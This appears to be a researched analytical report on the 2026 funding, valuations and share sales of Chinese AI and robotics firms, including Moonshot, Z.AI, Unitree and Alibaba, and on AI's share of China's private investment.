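An outside test supports Moonshot's main claim. China Money Network's *China’s Moonshot AI Prepares for IPO in Hong Kong* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many benchmarks. The ranking does not show how close K3 was to Fable on any particular task.

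Moonshot released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23. Moonshot made it by training K3 further rather than building a new model from scratch. It did even better than K3, scoring higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Franzen expected it to become the best open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights, which the company planned to do on November 4.

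The release came amid allegations about paid influencers. The allegations are a reason to distrust enthusiastic posts about the model, but they do not affect Artificial Analysis's tests.

Z.AI advertised that GLM-5.3 equaled Mythos 5 in cybersecurity, while Moonshot deliberately limited its new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). Such limits are weaker in an open-weight model because anyone who downloads it can train it further to try to remove them.

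### Anthropic's accusation of distillation

Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies, including Z.AI and Moonshot, of breaking its rules by distilling its models on a large scale, which means training other models on their answers. The Journal reported in August that neither Z.AI nor Moonshot had commented.

China Money Network reports more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account. It names Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax but presents them as the victims. That must be a mistake, because Claude is Anthropic's model and Anthropic could detect fraudulent accounts on it. The figures cover the three developers together and exclude Z.AI, so they do not show how much either Z.AI or Moonshot allegedly did.

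Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders cannot check its records. But the accusation is plausible, because people at Chinese model developers told the Journal that distillation is common worldwide and that some Chinese companies may use it more aggressively than American ones. Moonshot's and Z.AI's silence is weak evidence either way, since companies preparing to sell shares have legal reasons not to discuss such a charge.

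Even if the accusation is true, distillation could explain only part of the companies' success. A company can use Claude's answers to train a model to solve problems, but it can't learn from them how Anthropic built Claude or how to train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The founders and their teams had been doing this kind of research for years. Nobody can tell from test results how much distillation helped, because the tests measure what a model can do, not how it learned to do it.

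The companies could still lose customers over the accusation. Moonshot has been in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about letting them offer Kimi to their cloud customers and share the revenue, according to China Money Network. Such deals would also ease its shortage of computing power, which demand for K3 made worse. But US officials have been scrutinizing Moonshot over alleged technology infringements, and an American ban on its models would end any such deals.

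### The two companies' finances

Z.AI publishes its accounts because it is listed. Moonshot's application to list in Hong Kong is confidential, so its accounts are not yet public. The table combines company figures and press reports.

| | Z.AI | Moonshot AI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2019 | 2023 |
| Private funding | About 8.4 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) in eight rounds before January 2026 | More than $2 billion in the May 2026 round alone |
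| Stock-market funding, including convertible bonds | About HK$75.6 billion ($9.6 billion), January to September 2026 | None by early December 2026 |
| Value of the company | $6.6 billion (January 8, 2026); $170 billion (June 22); $20.5 billion (November 24) | $18 billion (May 2026); $30 billion (July); $50 billion (September) |
| Revenue | 724 million yuan (2025); 954 million yuan (first half of 2026) | Not public |
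| Annual recurring revenue | $1 billion (July 2026) | $300 million (June 2026) |
| Net loss | 4.7 billion yuan (2025); 2.1 billion yuan (first half of 2026) | Not public |
| Main models of 2026 | GLM-5.2 (June), GLM-5.3 (August) | Kimi K3 (July), Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) |

The totals for Z.AI's private funding and stock-market funding come from *智谱万亿过山车* (2026), an investor's column on 东方财富网. The investor used AI to collect the data, but the totals are close to those in the Journal and in reports on the individual share sales.

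Z.AI's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about five times that of a year earlier, and its loss shrank by 12 percent. It lost 2.2 yuan for every yuan of revenue, compared with 6.5 in 2025. It spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development, about as much as it lost.

Z.AI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, fell from about 50 percent to 26 percent, according to the column, even though the margin on its online service rose from slightly below zero to 25 percent. The overall margin fell because the online service, which is less profitable than installing models for customers, became most of the business.

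### How Z.AI's value rose and fell

Companies that China regards as national champions usually list on the mainland first, according to *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026). When Z.AI listed in Hong Kong instead, in January 2026, Shanghai did not yet have workable rules for a model developer with large losses, which may explain the choice.

At the listing price, Z.AI was worth about HK$51 billion, nearly twice its value in the last private round. The table shows how quickly its value changed after that. Each value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, which grew from about 440 million to 488 million as Z.AI sold new ones.

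| Date in 2026 | Share price | Approximate value | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 8 | HK$116.20 | $6.6 billion | Listing in Hong Kong |
| June 17 | HK$1,660 | $94 billion | Release of GLM-5.2 |
| June 22 | HK$2,980 | $170 billion | Highest price, reached during trading |
| July 17 | HK$1,186 | $70 billion | Release of Kimi K3 |
| September 1 | HK$1,230 | $73 billion | Day after the half-year results |
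| October 2 | HK$626.50 | $39 billion | After the second share placement |
| November 24 | HK$329.40 | $20.5 billion | Continued decline |

The November price comes from 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026). The shares rose as much as 15 percent that morning before falling. They lost more than 11 percent during trading the next day, according to 东方财富网's *港股大模型股震荡走低 智谱跌超11%* (2026).

Yicai Global dates the stock's highest price to June 26, but 财经网 had already reported it on June 24, so June 22 must be right. Estimates of the company's value at that price range from HK$1.27 trillion to HK$1.33 trillion, and the higher one fits the number of shares better.

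#### Why the shares rose so far

GLM-5.2 was an obvious reason for the rise in Z.AI's shares, which gained 12.6 percent on the day of the model's release and 26.1 percent the day after, according to 财新网's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026). But the model may not explain the whole rise, because on the release day the Shanghai exchange also published its guideline and Z.AI's preparation for a Shanghai listing reached its final check.

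There were also very few shares to buy. Z.AI sold about 37 million shares in January, but large investors who had committed in advance took nearly 26 million of them and could not sell for six months. That left about 12 million for everyone else, less than 3 percent of the company, according to the column. A small amount of buying could therefore raise the price a lot. The $170 billion value was that price multiplied by all of Z.AI's shares, and the owners could never have sold the whole company for that much.

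The large investors became free to sell their shares on July 8. At about the same time, Z.AI began its first share placement, selling nearly 20 million new shares at HK$1,588 each. Within days, several times as many shares were available to trade.

#### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot then released K3, and by the afternoon of July 17 Z.AI's shares were down 23 percent, according to the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์'s *หุ้น Zhipu AI ดิ่ง 23%* (2026). Investors who had bought in the placement about a week earlier had lost a quarter of their money.

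K3 was good news for Chinese AI as a whole, but investors evidently saw it as a threat to Z.AI, whose lead had lasted only a month. Customers who liked GLM-5.2 because it was cheap and open could now get a larger model with the same advantages.

US stocks also fell after K3's release, according to Combs. Martin Roberge, an analyst at Canaccord Genuity, called K3 a cheaper choice for users. A cheap model of nearly the same quality makes it harder for American developers to charge high prices.

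#### The second sale and the Shanghai plan

In September Z.AI sold 21.97 million new shares for about $2 billion and convertible bonds for about $3 billion (Wu, 2026, *China’s Z.AI raises $5 billion from new share, convertible bond sales*). The shares cost HK$714 each, less than half the July price, and the bonds paid no interest (Dina, 2026, *Z.ai raises $5bn in Hong Kong including $3bn of zero-interest bonds*). Lenders accept zero interest when they expect to profit by exchanging their bonds for shares. By November 24, the shares had fallen 79 percent from the July price and 54 percent from the September price.

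Z.AI still wants to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai. It plans to spend 12 billion on its main models, 2 billion on its online service and 1 billion on general business needs, according to 财经网. The exchange had not accepted an application by October 4, the column reported, and there was no sign of a listing by early December.

The falling share price makes this plan harder to carry out. According to the column, Z.AI can issue at most 38.8 million shares in the offering, so it would need to sell them for at least 387 yuan (about HK$450) each to raise the full amount. That is over a third more than the Hong Kong price on November 24. If mainland investors paid the Hong Kong price, Z.AI would raise only about 11 billion yuan.

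The exchange may also ask why Z.AI needs more money. Even without the convertible bonds, Z.AI raised about 45 billion yuan in Hong Kong in 2026, enough to fund more than ten years of research and development at its first-half rate of spending. The company must be planning to spend much faster. Tang's team is already training a model that it hopes will carry out research tasks lasting several weeks, people familiar with the plans told the Journal.

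Another test comes in January 2027, when most investors who bought before the listing can start to sell. Those who bought in the last private round would still make a large profit at the November price, so they have good reason to sell if they expect a further decline.

### Moonshot's private rounds and listing plans

Moonshot's value rose from $8 billion to $50 billion in 2026, although its shares did not trade on an exchange. *China's Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) reported on July 22, five days after K3's release, that Moonshot had closed a round at $30 billion.

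That same day, TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly plans final pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation* (2026) reported that talks on the next round would start in August. The $50 billion valuation did not include the new investors' money. The round was still under way in early September, when Moonshot filed confidentially for its Hong Kong listing.

K3 can justify some of this increase, but the $30 billion valuation came before K3. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026), published two days after the model came out, reports that Moonshot was already seeking a higher valuation when it told investors about its listing plans. Investors had probably agreed on most of the terms before they could see how well K3 did in outside tests.

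Goldman Sachs, CICC and Deutsche Bank are preparing the $3 billion Hong Kong offering, which by October was expected in early 2027.

Moonshot's future shareholders can judge its price against that of Z.AI, whose shares have fallen. On November 24, Z.AI was worth about 20 times the annual recurring revenue it had reached in July. At the same ratio, Moonshot would need annual recurring revenue of about $2.5 billion to be worth $50 billion, more than eight times what it had in June. K3 and K3.1 Pro have probably increased its revenue since then, but unless the increase is enormous, Moonshot will have to persuade investors to pay much more per dollar of revenue than they pay for Z.AI.

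## What did Unitree's and Alibaba's share sales in August 2026 show?

Unitree and Alibaba sold new shares worth about 75 billion yuan (about $11 billion) in August 2026. Both were profitable, so neither needed the fifth listing standard that Beijing had just opened to large-model developers. Investors paid extremely high prices for the few shares in Unitree, a small robot maker, but Alibaba had to sell its shares at a discount to raise money for its data centers.

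Chu (2026), in *China's AI buildout bolstered by Unitree’s IPO, Alibaba's issuance*, treated the two deals as part of a wider rush of AI fundraising. Alibaba accounted for more than nine-tenths of the 75 billion yuan raised. The fundraising also extended beyond AI. By August 24 the Shanghai exchange had accepted the memory maker YMTC's application to raise 33 billion yuan, and the fashion retailer Shein had launched a Hong Kong IPO, according to headlines alongside TechNode's *Alibaba raises HK$80 billion through a share placement to fund AI infrastructure* (2026).

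### Unitree's 73-day review

Unitree makes humanoid and four-legged robots. Its revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, to 1.70 billion yuan (about $250 million), and it earned a net profit of 278 million yuan. *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至* (张, 2026) reported that revenue from humanoids rose from 3 million yuan in 2023 to 868 million in 2025, surpassing revenue from the four-legged robots.

The Shanghai exchange accepted Unitree's application on March 20, and its listing committee approved it 73 days later, on June 1, a record pace according to Xinhua's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). But the 73 days cover only the middle of the process. Unitree had already gone through the exchange's confidential pre-review, so the exchange knew the case well by March. The CSRC registered the offering a month after the committee's approval, and trading began on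 August 19, five months after the exchange accepted the application.

Unitree was also an easier case than a model developer would be. It was profitable and had sold tens of thousands of robots, while a developer using the fifth standard has to persuade the exchange that enough people use its model. DeepSeek and ModelBest may therefore face longer reviews than Unitree did.

### What did the oversubscription measure?

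Unitree offered about 40.45 million new shares, equal to 10 percent of its total shares after the sale. Institutional investors bid for 71.46 billion shares, 2,761 times as many as Unitree had initially reserved for them. Retail investors applied for more than 8,000 times the shares available to them, a record for the STAR Market, according to China Daily's *Unitree raises hopes of mega market debut* (2026).

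At the offer price of 150.80 yuan, the institutional bids alone came to about 10.8 trillion yuan, more than the committed capital of all China's government guidance funds. Bidders did not need to have that much money, because investors applied on August 10 and had until August 12 to pay, and only for the shares they had won. A large application therefore tied up little money and improved the chance of getting some shares.

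Retail investors applied for Unitree shares in lots of 500, at 75,400 yuan per lot. Anyone who won a lot could have sold it at the opening price for a profit of about 475,000 yuan, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics opens 629.44% higher per share on Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026). The oversubscription shows that a huge number of investors expected the shares to trade above the offer price, but not how much money they had or how much they thought Unitree was worth.

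The institutional bids don't help much with that last question either. Unitree and its bank, CITIC Securities, discarded the highest bids and set the price no higher than the median of the rest, according to the offering announcement in 中国证券报. The median bids of fund managers, insurers and securities firms were all between 152.38 and 152.50 yuan. Investors who valued a young robot maker independently would be unlikely to agree so closely. Under these rules, a bidder does best by guessing what the others will bid, because a bid that is too high or too low wins no shares.

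### How much was Unitree worth?

Before the pricing, Chinese investment banks expected Unitree to be valued at more than 40 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026). Unitree's target of 4.2 billion yuan for a tenth of the company implied a valuation of 42 billion. The company raised 6.1 billion, or 5.92 billion after costs.

The company had 404.5 million shares after the offering. At 150.80 yuan each, they were worth about 61 billion yuan, or 36 times 2025 revenue. The same calculation gives the other values in the table.

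| Time in 2026 | Share price | Value of the company | Multiple of 2025 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 150.80 yuan | 61 billion yuan | 36 |
| August 19, opening | 1,100 yuan | 445 billion yuan | 262 |
| August 19, midday | 884 yuan | 358 billion yuan | 210 |
| August 19, close | 845 yuan | 342 billion yuan | 201 |
| September 18, close | 514.98 yuan | 208 billion yuan | 123 |
| October 15, low | 404.03 yuan | 163 billion yuan | 96 |
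| November 23, close | 708 yuan | 286 billion yuan | 169 |
| November 30, early afternoon | 818.25 yuan | 331 billion yuan | 195 |

Even the offer price was high. In its listing document, Unitree compared itself with two robot makers listed in Hong Kong, UBTech and Dobot, whose shares traded at about 20 times revenue. UBTech's 2025 revenue was about 2 billion yuan, more than Unitree's, and the company was worth 39 billion yuan. At the end of its first day of trading, Unitree was worth almost nine times as much. Unitree was profitable and the other two were not, which justifies some of the difference.

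Unitree's profits do not justify the price either. The offer price valued the company at 219 times its 2025 net profit, or 103 times excluding one-off items. The average for Chinese makers of general equipment was about 39 times.

Unitree would need revenue of nearly 17 billion yuan, ten times its 2025 revenue, for its value on November 30 to be 20 times revenue. Its revenue grew by 48.5 percent in the first half of 2026, and at that rate it would take almost six years to reach that level.

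There are also reasons to doubt that Unitree can grow that fast for so long. In the first quarter, its profit excluding one-off items fell by more than half from a year earlier as its research and selling costs rose. It earns about 44 percent of its revenue abroad. On July 28, the US Federal Communications Commission stopped authorizing most new models of advanced robots made outside the United States, though Unitree can keep selling its existing models there.

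#### Why the first-day price was so high

As with Z.AI in June, very few shares were available to buy. Only 30.1 million, or 7.4 percent of the company, could be traded on the first day, and at midday they were worth about 27 billion yuan.

Large first-day gains were common that month. *鲸算π丨宇树科技上市满月，市值蒸发超2300亿元* (董 and 任, 2026) compares 15 companies that listed in August. Unitree closed its first day 460 percent above its offer price, and two of the others rose even more. By their 20th day of trading, all 15 had fallen from their first-day prices, most by 20 to 40 percent. Unitree's jump therefore reflects how Chinese companies price their IPOs as much as it reflects interest in robots.

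The low offer price of 150.80 yuan a share cost Unitree a lot of money. At the first-day closing price, the same shares would have brought in 34 billion yuan. Unitree could not have sold all of them at that price, which depended on how few were available, but most of the gain went to the people who received shares at the offer price.

### Unitree's shares and spending since August

By October 15, Unitree's shares had fallen 63 percent from their opening price. They then doubled in less than four weeks, according to 东方财富网's *404.03元→809元！宇树科技18个交易日股价翻倍 市值重回3000亿元* (2026). A paper in which Apple researchers tested a control system for humanoid robots on Unitree's G1 may have contributed to the rise.

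Government measures may have helped later in November. On November 22 regulators announced steps to stop a fall in mainland shares. One step raised the amount investors could borrow to buy shares from 100 yuan to 125 yuan for every 100 yuan of collateral. The next day four government departments published a plan encouraging the use of robots in elderly care, and Unitree's shares rose by the 20 percent daily limit. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua thought the rally was partly short-term speculation (quoted in Zhang, 2026, *Unitree Robotics shares surge 20% as humanoid robot companies rally*).

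On November 30, Unitree's shares were trading at more than five times the offer price, according to 东方财富网's *宇树科技差0.03元翻绿！股价午后快速回落* (2026). By then, Z.AI's shares in Hong Kong had lost almost 90% of their peak value. One difference is that Z.AI's large investors had been free to sell since July, while nearly all of Unitree's early investors cannot sell until at least August 2027. Nobody knows yet whether enough buyers will want those shares near the current price.

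Before the listing, Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that the IPO had given investors a "valuation anchor" for humanoid robot makers. In its first three and a half months of trading, Unitree's value ranged from 163 billion to 445 billion yuan, so it is a poor guide to what other robot makers are worth.

Unitree plans to spend 4.2 billion yuan of the proceeds on AI models for robots, the robots themselves, new products and a factory, which leaves about 1.7 billion yuan. The model research is closest to Beijing's AI policy, and Unitree was behind in it. The company spent only 145 million yuan on research and development in 2025, less than 9 percent of revenue, and was not yet using its own general-purpose AI models in its products on a large scale.

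In September, Unitree showed robots fighting while controlled by one of its AI models and launched the G1+, a 95,000-yuan humanoid. Both came within a month of the listing, so the money it raised can have contributed little to either.

### Alibaba's HK$80 billion placement

Alibaba was already listed in Hong Kong and New York, so it could raise money much faster. It published its quarterly results on Thursday, August 20, launched a share placement on Sunday and announced the price before trading on Monday. It sold 710 million new shares at HK$112.70 each, raising HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion). This was the largest sale of new shares ever by a company already listed in Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *Alibaba launches $10 billion Hong Kong share placement to fund AI spending* (2026).

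The price was 8.4 percent below Friday's closing price in Hong Kong, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba Plunges After Unveiling USD10.2 Billion Share Placement Plan* (2026). Reuters put the discount at 3.6 percent from the most recent close, probably because it used the price in New York, where trading ends hours later. If so, Alibaba's shares had fallen about 5 percent there on Friday, before the company announced the sale.

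Two people familiar with the deal told Reuters that demand was strong and that sovereign wealth funds were among the buyers. Alibaba enlarged the sale because investors wanted more shares than it had first offered. None of the sources said how many times oversubscribed the sale was, and people involved in a share sale have reason to describe it as popular. But investors were ordering billions of dollars' worth of shares for delivery on Wednesday, so their orders are better evidence than the bids for Unitree that investors would actually put in money. American investors could not take part because Alibaba had not registered the shares under US securities law.

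### Why did Alibaba's shares fall?

On Monday morning Alibaba's shares were down 9.5 percent at HK$111.30, slightly below the price new investors had just agreed to pay. It was the steepest one-day fall in more than a year, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *Alibaba raises $10 billion to keep up in the AI race*.

Yicai Global pointed to dilution, the reduction in each existing shareholder's stake in the company. Alibaba's reported earnings per share imply that it had roughly 19.5 billion shares before the sale, so the new shares made up about 3.5 percent of the total afterward. An investor who had owned 1 percent of Alibaba now owned about 0.965 percent.

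But that investor also owned part of the HK$80 billion in new cash, and lost only because Alibaba had sold the new shares below the market price. The discount was worth about 0.3 percent when spread over all the shares. Dilution therefore explains very little of the fall, which reduced Alibaba's market value by nearly three times as much as the company had raised.

If the New York price had already dropped on Friday, about half of Monday's fall in Hong Kong was a delayed reaction to that drop. The rest probably reflected doubts about Alibaba's spending. Gonzalez said investors worldwide feared that technology companies' revenue was not keeping up with their AI spending. Alibaba was asking shareholders for $10 billion days after reporting a 75 percent drop in net profit. It had not sold shares this way since listing in Hong Kong in 2019.

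#### The 75 percent drop in profit

Alibaba's profit fell only partly because of the AI spending cited in Reuters' *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026). A company pays for a data center at once but deducts the cost from its profit over several years. Alibaba's results announcement, *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), also attributed the drop to smaller gains from selling investments and from changes in the value of the stakes it still held. Its adjusted profit, which leaves out such items, fell by 38 percent.

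The next quarter's results show how misleading the headline figure can be. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports them. Changes are from a year earlier.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 269.0 billion yuan (up 9 percent) | 271.5 billion yuan (up 10 percent) |
| Net profit for ordinary shareholders | 10.5 billion yuan (down 76 percent) | 64.5 billion yuan (up 207 percent) |
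| Adjusted net profit | 20.7 billion yuan (down 38 percent) | 19.9 billion yuan (up 92 percent) |
| AI cloud and computing revenue | 48.4 billion yuan (up 45 percent) | 61.0 billion yuan (up 53 percent) |
| Capital spending | 67.7 billion yuan (up 75 percent) | 50.5 billion yuan (up 60 percent) |
| Free cash flow | Minus 44.7 billion yuan | Minus 34.5 billion yuan |

Alibaba's net profit rose sixfold from one quarter to the next, mainly because its investments gained value, while its adjusted profit barely changed. Free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, is a better measure of the financial strain from AI, and it was negative in both quarters.

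### What Alibaba needed the money for

Alibaba had ample cash before the placement. At the end of June it held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments, before subtracting debts. That was enough to cover more than ten quarters of net cash outflow at the latest quarter's rate. The placement raised the equivalent of about 69 billion yuan, roughly what Alibaba had spent on capital investment in that quarter.

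In November Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said investment would peak in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and that he expected cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. With the money from the share sale, Alibaba can get through that period without running its reserves down as far.

Alibaba promised to spend all the proceeds on AI, mainly on infrastructure, but did not say how much would go to chips, data centers or models. Outsiders cannot trace the money because it mixes with the rest of Alibaba's cash. If Alibaba kept spending at the September quarter's pace, it had spent an amount equal to most of the proceeds by early December. The company said higher prices for chip components were one reason its spending increased, so some of that spending bought no extra computing power.

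Wu told investors in August that the computing investments would pay for themselves within three years, and perhaps in two and a half. The cloud business's adjusted operating profit more than doubled in the September quarter, which supports some of this optimism. But the division that develops Alibaba's models and runs its Qwen chatbot lost 10.5 billion yuan in the same quarter.

Wu also said in November that Alibaba might reduce its long-term investment plan because governments were changing their rules on computing. Shareholders had provided $10 billion for the expansion less than three months earlier. If Alibaba cuts the plan, it will have sold shares at a discount to raise money it may not have needed.

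### Investors' appetite and the state's part

Alibaba takes in more revenue in a day than Unitree did in all of 2025. Yet at the end of Unitree's first day of trading, its market value was more than a sixth of Alibaba's after the placement. The two prices came from very different markets. Unitree's investors were trading a small number of new shares, and many were probably hoping for a quick profit. Alibaba had to find buyers for 11 times as much stock, and its existing shareholders could sell whenever they disliked the company's plans.

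Alibaba's sale is therefore the better measure of how much money was available for AI. Investors provided $10 billion within days, but only at a discount and to one of China's largest companies. An unprofitable developer could not assume it would get the same terms.

The state was much more involved in Unitree's listing. The exchange and the CSRC had to approve it, and state investors bought shares as strategic investors, who are guaranteed an allocation at the offer price if they agree not to sell for a set period. The national social security fund and the investment arms of China National Petroleum, China Southern Power Grid and China Telecom together paid about 550 million yuan, or 9 percent of what Unitree raised, and must hold their shares for at least a year. DeepSeek bought another 141 million yuan's worth and agreed to hold them for three years, according to 证券时报's *宇树科技发行价150.8元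 DeepSeek参与配售*.

Many other investors wanted Unitree's shares, so the company did not need the state's money. The state investors may be more useful as customers and partners. In November, China National Petroleum's investment arm and a sister company agreed to set up a joint venture with Unitree to develop industrial robots, according to *宇树科技盘中市值重回3000亿元* (胡, 2026). The state investors' stake, bought for 550 million yuan, was worth about 3 billion at the November 30 share price.

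Alibaba's placement required no change in Beijing's policy. The state-backed investment bank CICC helped arrange it, alongside Morgan Stanley, HSBC and UBS, but there is no report that Chinese state funds bought a significant share.

Unitree's listing may still matter to the developers waiting to use the new rules. Z.AI, for example, can raise all the money it wants in Shanghai only if mainland investors pay well above its late-November share price in Hong Kong. Mainland investors have paid a far larger premium than that for Unitree over robot makers listed in Hong Kong. But Unitree had no Hong Kong shares, so investors couldn't compare two prices for the same company, as they can with Z.AI.

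## How much of China's equity investment went to AI in 2026?

AI companies probably received nearly half of the money that investors put into private Chinese companies in the first half of 2026, if AI includes robots, self-driving cars and AI chips. Whether most of this money came from the state is less certain, because the available figures mainly show who finances investment funds, not who paid for stakes in AI companies.

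Both claims come from one sentence in the Wall Street Journal profile that To Vima carried. The Journal attributes them to the Investment Association of Central State-Owned Enterprises but does not explain what the association counts as equity investment, as AI or as a government-backed fund. No Chinese original of the estimate is known. The phrase "most of it from government-backed funds" could describe either the AI money or all equity investment in China.

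### Where "nearly half" may come from

The closest match is a figure from IT Juzi, a Chinese company that tracks start-up funding. AI companies raised 307.7 billion yuan (about $46 billion) in the first half of 2026, or 48.6 percent of all the money in private rounds. 吴 (2026) published the figure in *上半年，VC们的钱一半投向了AI，光这30家公司就融了超1700亿元* in early July, about a month before the Journal's article. The association may have used it, though nothing confirms this. 吴 does not give the state's share, so that part of the claim must have another source.

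IT Juzi's AI total covers every deal tagged "AI" in its database, whatever the company's industry, except IPOs, later share sales by listed companies, and mergers. However, it includes, apparently by mistake, HK$2.9 billion that the self-driving company Momenta raised from cornerstone investors, who agree in advance to buy shares in an IPO. That is less than 1 percent of the total.

The 48.6 percent share implies that private companies in all industries raised about 633 billion yuan. AI accounted for only 22.5 percent of the deals, but the average AI deal was worth 256 million yuan, more than three times the average in other industries.

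Other reports of about 300 billion yuan add little confirmation. Hu (2026), in *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025*, attributes the number to IT Juzi. The Beijing Municipal Government's figures for the city also imply a national total of roughly 300 billion yuan. But they closely match IT Juzi's figures for Beijing (95.5 billion yuan, or 31 percent of the national total), so the city government probably used IT Juzi's data.

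The research firm Zero2IPO reportedly counted more than 110 billion yuan of AI investment in the first quarter, about 47 percent of the 234.4 billion invested across all industries. This is a better check because Zero2IPO keeps its own database and the quarter ended well before DeepSeek closed its huge first round. Its AI figure is also compatible with IT Juzi's total. IT Juzi recorded more than 40 billion yuan in each of April and May and more than 100 billion in June, which leaves at most about 128 billion for the first quarter.

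### Why the totals differ

Other counts of the same market vary widely. The table shows the main ones for 2026, in billions of yuan.

| Source of the data | Period | AI investment | All investment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT Juzi, in 吴 | First half | 307.7 | About 633 (implied) | Private rounds tagged as AI, including robots and AI chips |
| Zero2IPO | First quarter | Over 110 | 234.4 | Definition of AI not reported |
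| Database of the newspaper 21世纪经济报道 | Half a year | 227 | Not reported | AI and its applications |
| The technology site 智东西 | First half | 126.2 | Not reported | 77 AI rounds of at least 100 million yuan |
| CVSource | First half | Amount not reported; 801 deals | 828.5 | AI and semiconductors as separate fields |
| Unnamed source, in 中财网 | First half | Not reported | 565.4 | All equity investment |

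The figure of 227 billion yuan comes from 覃 (2026), in *半年融资2270亿*. 杨 (2026) gives the lowest AI total in *超3000亿！中国AI创企半年猛吸金，77笔上亿融资流向谁？* and explains that IT Juzi's total is higher because it includes robot makers, chip companies and small rounds.

Small rounds can explain only part of that gap. IT Juzi counted 1,203 AI deals, 1,126 more than 智东西. If each extra deal had been worth just under 100 million yuan, together they would have added less than 113 billion yuan, but the gap is 181 billion. So at least 69 billion must come from large rounds that 智东西 left out, many of them probably in robotics.

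#### Robots and chips

According to IT Juzi, companies that combine AI with robots and other machines raised 90.6 billion yuan. If these companies did not count as AI, AI's share of private investment would fall from 48.6 to 34 percent.

Computing infrastructure, including AI chips, raised another 72.6 billion yuan. Subtracting this as well could remove some companies twice, because IT Juzi puts some in several categories. Its totals for large models, infrastructure, robots and AI-generated media add up to 383 billion yuan, far more than the AI total. Depending on the overlap, AI's share without robots and infrastructure would be between 23 and 34 percent.

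Companies in the large-model category, which includes DeepSeek and Moonshot, raised 159.9 billion yuan, about a quarter of all private investment. This figure is the better measure of how much went to Chinese competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The data provider CVSource defines AI more narrowly and counts semiconductors separately, according to 每日经济新闻. AI made up only 801 of its 6,317 deals, or 13 percent. The newspaper does not report how much money these AI deals raised, but electronics and information technology as a whole raised 330.4 billion yuan, or 40 percent of CVSource's total. If that sector includes CVSource's AI and chip companies, as seems likely, AI alone received less than 40 percent.

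#### The national total

Sources also disagree about the size of the whole market. 中财网's *国资掌控七成股权资金 2026募投规模强势回暖* (2026) puts it at 565.4 billion yuan, while CVSource has 828.5 billion. IT Juzi's AI total would be 54 percent of the first figure and 37 percent of the second. Neither percentage is a proper estimate, since a deal in one database may be missing from another, but they show how misleading it can be to take the AI total and the market total from different sources. IT Juzi's 48.6 percent and Zero2IPO's 47 percent avoid this problem because each takes both totals from one source.

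#### Announced deals and paid money

Databases often record a deal when a company or the press announces it, although investors may pay later or in installments. PwC's *中国企业并购市场* (2026) cautions that CVSource and another provider, LSEG, record only announced deals, some of which may never be completed. PwC's totals also leave out the value of deals with undisclosed prices.

AI's share of investment in the first half depends partly on the date used for DeepSeek's first funding round. IT Juzi recorded 51 billion yuan for the round in June, but DeepSeek registered the National AI Industry Investment Fund as a shareholder only in July. If IT Juzi had used the registration date, AI's share would have been 44 percent.

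The 565.4 billion yuan total may not include DeepSeek's round. According to 中财网, investment grew by 31.9 percent from a year earlier, or by 27 percent without the largest deals. If the 27 percent figure excludes the largest deals from 2026 but not from the year before, those deals were worth about 21 billion yuan, less than half the size of DeepSeek's round.

#### Stock-market sales

It is unknown whether the association included money that companies raised on the stock market. IT Juzi excluded such money, apart from the Momenta investment. Its figure for AI's share matches the Journal's wording, which is some evidence that the association also counted only private rounds.

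This choice matters even more for the second half of the year. Between July and September, Z.AI, Unitree and Alibaba raised about 116 billion yuan by selling new shares, more than a third of what private AI companies raised in the previous six months. IT Juzi's method would exclude all of it. But including stock-market sales would not necessarily raise AI's share of total investment, because a fair comparison would also have to include stock sales by banks, drug makers and every other kind of company.

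### How much a few large rounds matter

DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot together raised about 93 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, or 30 percent of the AI investment counted by IT Juzi. DeepSeek raised 51 billion yuan in one round, StepFun 23 billion in four and Moonshot 18.9 billion in two. In Yang's narrower count, the three companies received more than 70 percent of the money.

The next table shows how the 48.6 percent changes when the largest fundraisers are excluded from both the AI and national totals.

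| AI companies left out | AI's share of the remaining investment |
|---|---|
| None | 48.6 percent |
| DeepSeek | 44 percent |
| DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot | 40 percent |
| The ten early-stage and 20 later-stage companies that raised the most | 29 percent |

These calculations slightly understate AI's strength because they keep the largest deals in other industries. Even so, they show that "nearly half" describes where the money went much better than it describes the typical investment. Thirty AI companies raised 173 billion yuan, over a quarter of everything that private companies in China raised.

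Large rounds explain only part of AI's high share. Without the three leading developers, AI still received 40 percent of the money, and Zero2IPO put AI's first-quarter share at about 47 percent already without DeepSeek. More than half of IT Juzi's AI deals were at the earliest stages, where the average company raised 73 million yuan.

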